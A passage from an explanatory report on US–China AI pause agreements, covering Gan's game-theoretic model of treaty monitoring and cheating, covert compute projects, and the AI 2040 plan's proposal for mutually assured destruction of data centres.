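To get these numbers, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over powerful AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. The values are illustrative, and Gan has no evidence of how much governments actually value survival or control.

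Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both could have had 2.5.

Monitoring changes this if the cheat's rival can find out and restart in time. The cheat then gets only the value of a race, 1.0. If p is the chance of timely discovery, a country will comply as long as

2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

Cheating has no expected gain when p, the chance of being caught, is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if they might miss it, because a country loses more if caught (1.5) than it gains if it succeeds (0.7).

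However, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The agreement would hold because neither side wanted to take the risk, and a government that misjudged how much the other valued control would have little protection. To reduce a cheat's chance of success to 10%, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which at Gan's prices would cost more than three times what each gains from the agreement.

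The threat to restart must also be believable. It is believable in the table, where racing is worth 1.0 and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. But if governments believed that a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait than join it, so the threat would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and Gan finds that in this 80% case the agreement can hold only between month 6.1 and month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a risk of only 25%, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once.

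### Why the agreement weakens with time

The time available to respond is the follower's catch-up time, which is 12 months at the start. Neither country's models improve during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips. A follower that starts cheating later has more compute and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. With less time to discover a breach, inspectors have to search more intensively:

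monitoring needed = 0.383 ÷ response window

Monitoring here means the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret project, and each unit costs each country 27. A country will accept a monitoring cost no higher than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so the highest rate it will accept is 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056. At that rate, the agreement needs a response window of at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring cost for each country | Would both countries pay it? |
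|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost exceeds the gain after month 18.9. Gan calls this limit the agreement clock, and it depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change from the main example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
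| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, the calculation stops at month 31.8 only because the planned three-year pause is nearly over. By then, a cheating party would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

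Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable without making cheating more attractive. Verifying it would take few resources if the same inspectors could check both promises.

Closely matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months. That is too short for the agreement to start at the usual monitoring cost, but it can start at half that cost. If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. If a cheater needs the equivalent of 12 months' progress to win, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, cooperation never begins.

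Gan's model simplifies the politics considerably. Its inspectors never raise a false alarm, and letting them in costs money but reveals no military secrets. The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited out the full three years while its rival cheated would still reach top-expert-dominating AI first. Even when cooperation is possible, it isn't guaranteed, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

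Of the three designs, a full halt can do the most to preserve the time governments have to respond when a party cheats or leaves. That time shrinks as the supply of chips grows, and Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow governments to slow that growth by capping chip production. Under a speed limit, the chips and the permitted models both improve, and both may shorten the time to respond.

The five-year pause in *AI 2040* is far longer than 18.9 months, but under the plan compute would be growing more slowly by then. Forethought quotes a rate of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. At the middle of that range, compute would grow tenfold in five years, which takes only 20 months in Gan's scenario. By this rough comparison, the pause would run close to the limit. The plan would also bring China nearly level with the United States, and Gan's results for closely matched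 rivals suggest this would leave less time to respond.

### Hidden projects and broken deals

The *AI 2040* plan begins with a search for every existing chip. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* predicts that governments would trace 98.5% of them, mostly because sales are recorded and large data centres are hard to hide. Developing the equipment to monitor those data centres would take another one or two years.

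The authors calculate that a country hiding the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. One of them gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, and thinks an American one could do much the same. By Gan's square-root rule, a project with that 0.5% would do research at about 7% of the speed possible with all the world's compute, so one year's work would take 14 years. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate of how much compute speeds up research, it would take about 40 years.

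Others are less sure that inspectors could find everything important. *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that even facilities with 10,000 or 100,000 H100s might escape detection if a government worked hard to hide them. One answer, in the discussion of a MIRI post on covert projects, is that such a project would also need some of the few people who know how to build frontier models, and many of them would face strong social pressure not to take part.

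A hidden project could also use what everyone else publishes. A co-author of *AI 2040* has estimated how much it would gain under three levels of openness:

| Approach | Share of all progress that a hidden project could use | Share of safety-relevant information that outsiders would get |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all methods and code | 38% | 90% |
| Publish only filtered reports from isolated auditors | 24% | 40% |
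| Keep methods secret | 7% | Almost none |

The plan takes the first approach and tries to limit the downside by getting most new capability from extra chips, which a hidden project cannot copy.

The co-author puts the overall chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to, at around 20%. Another team member estimates a chance of about 50% that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. The co-author expects slightly better results from a broken deal than from a successful covert project, but considers breakdown the greater danger because it is much more likely. Both figures are personal judgments about a hypothetical agreement.

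If the yearly chance of breakdown were constant, a 50% chance over ten years would mean 29% over five years and 75% over twenty, which is a serious problem for a halt that might last decades. But the risk may differ between designs, because countries have fewer rules to quarrel over under a simple ban than under a managed advance, where they must keep agreeing on the next step.

The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after three years. Inspectors' inability to detect cheating was not the main problem in either case, which suggests that better monitoring would prevent only some breakdowns.

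### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

If the deal broke down, the compute built up under *AI 2040* could drive a much faster race, so the plan includes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted permission.

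The unusual locations are meant to make destruction of the chips likely without a war. Since the United States could not defend a data centre in Mongolia, it would have a strong reason to destroy the chips as it left, to keep China from capturing them. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips elsewhere, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If the deal broke down, the two countries would in theory return to roughly their old balance.

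Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier described a similar form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Under *AI 2040*, the countries would instead agree in advance to make their data centres vulnerable.

Forethought doubts that this would work. With so much compute available, a secret intelligence explosion might take days, so inspectors who needed several days to confirm a breach could be too late. The cheating country might also copy its new model elsewhere before anyone destroyed the data centres, disable the shutdown mechanism, or send troops to defend the site. Adding more countries would make enforcement harder. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy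 them.

Forethought worries most that a government able to destroy the chips would decide not to. The plan depends on China being willing to destroy American data centres, but China would lose its own in return, which would discourage it as the threat of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack. China would also come out weaker relative to the United States. By 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the reserves.

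To stop the cheating side from rebuilding quickly, the other side would have to destroy data centres, chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A president who had not negotiated the deal and was less afraid of AI might prefer to race instead. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of both sides' economies.

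A government might also use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that each country would accept a definite new danger to avoid an uncertain one. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain an advantage by destroying everyone's chips. The threat used to enforce the agreement could therefore make the two governments less willing to sign it.
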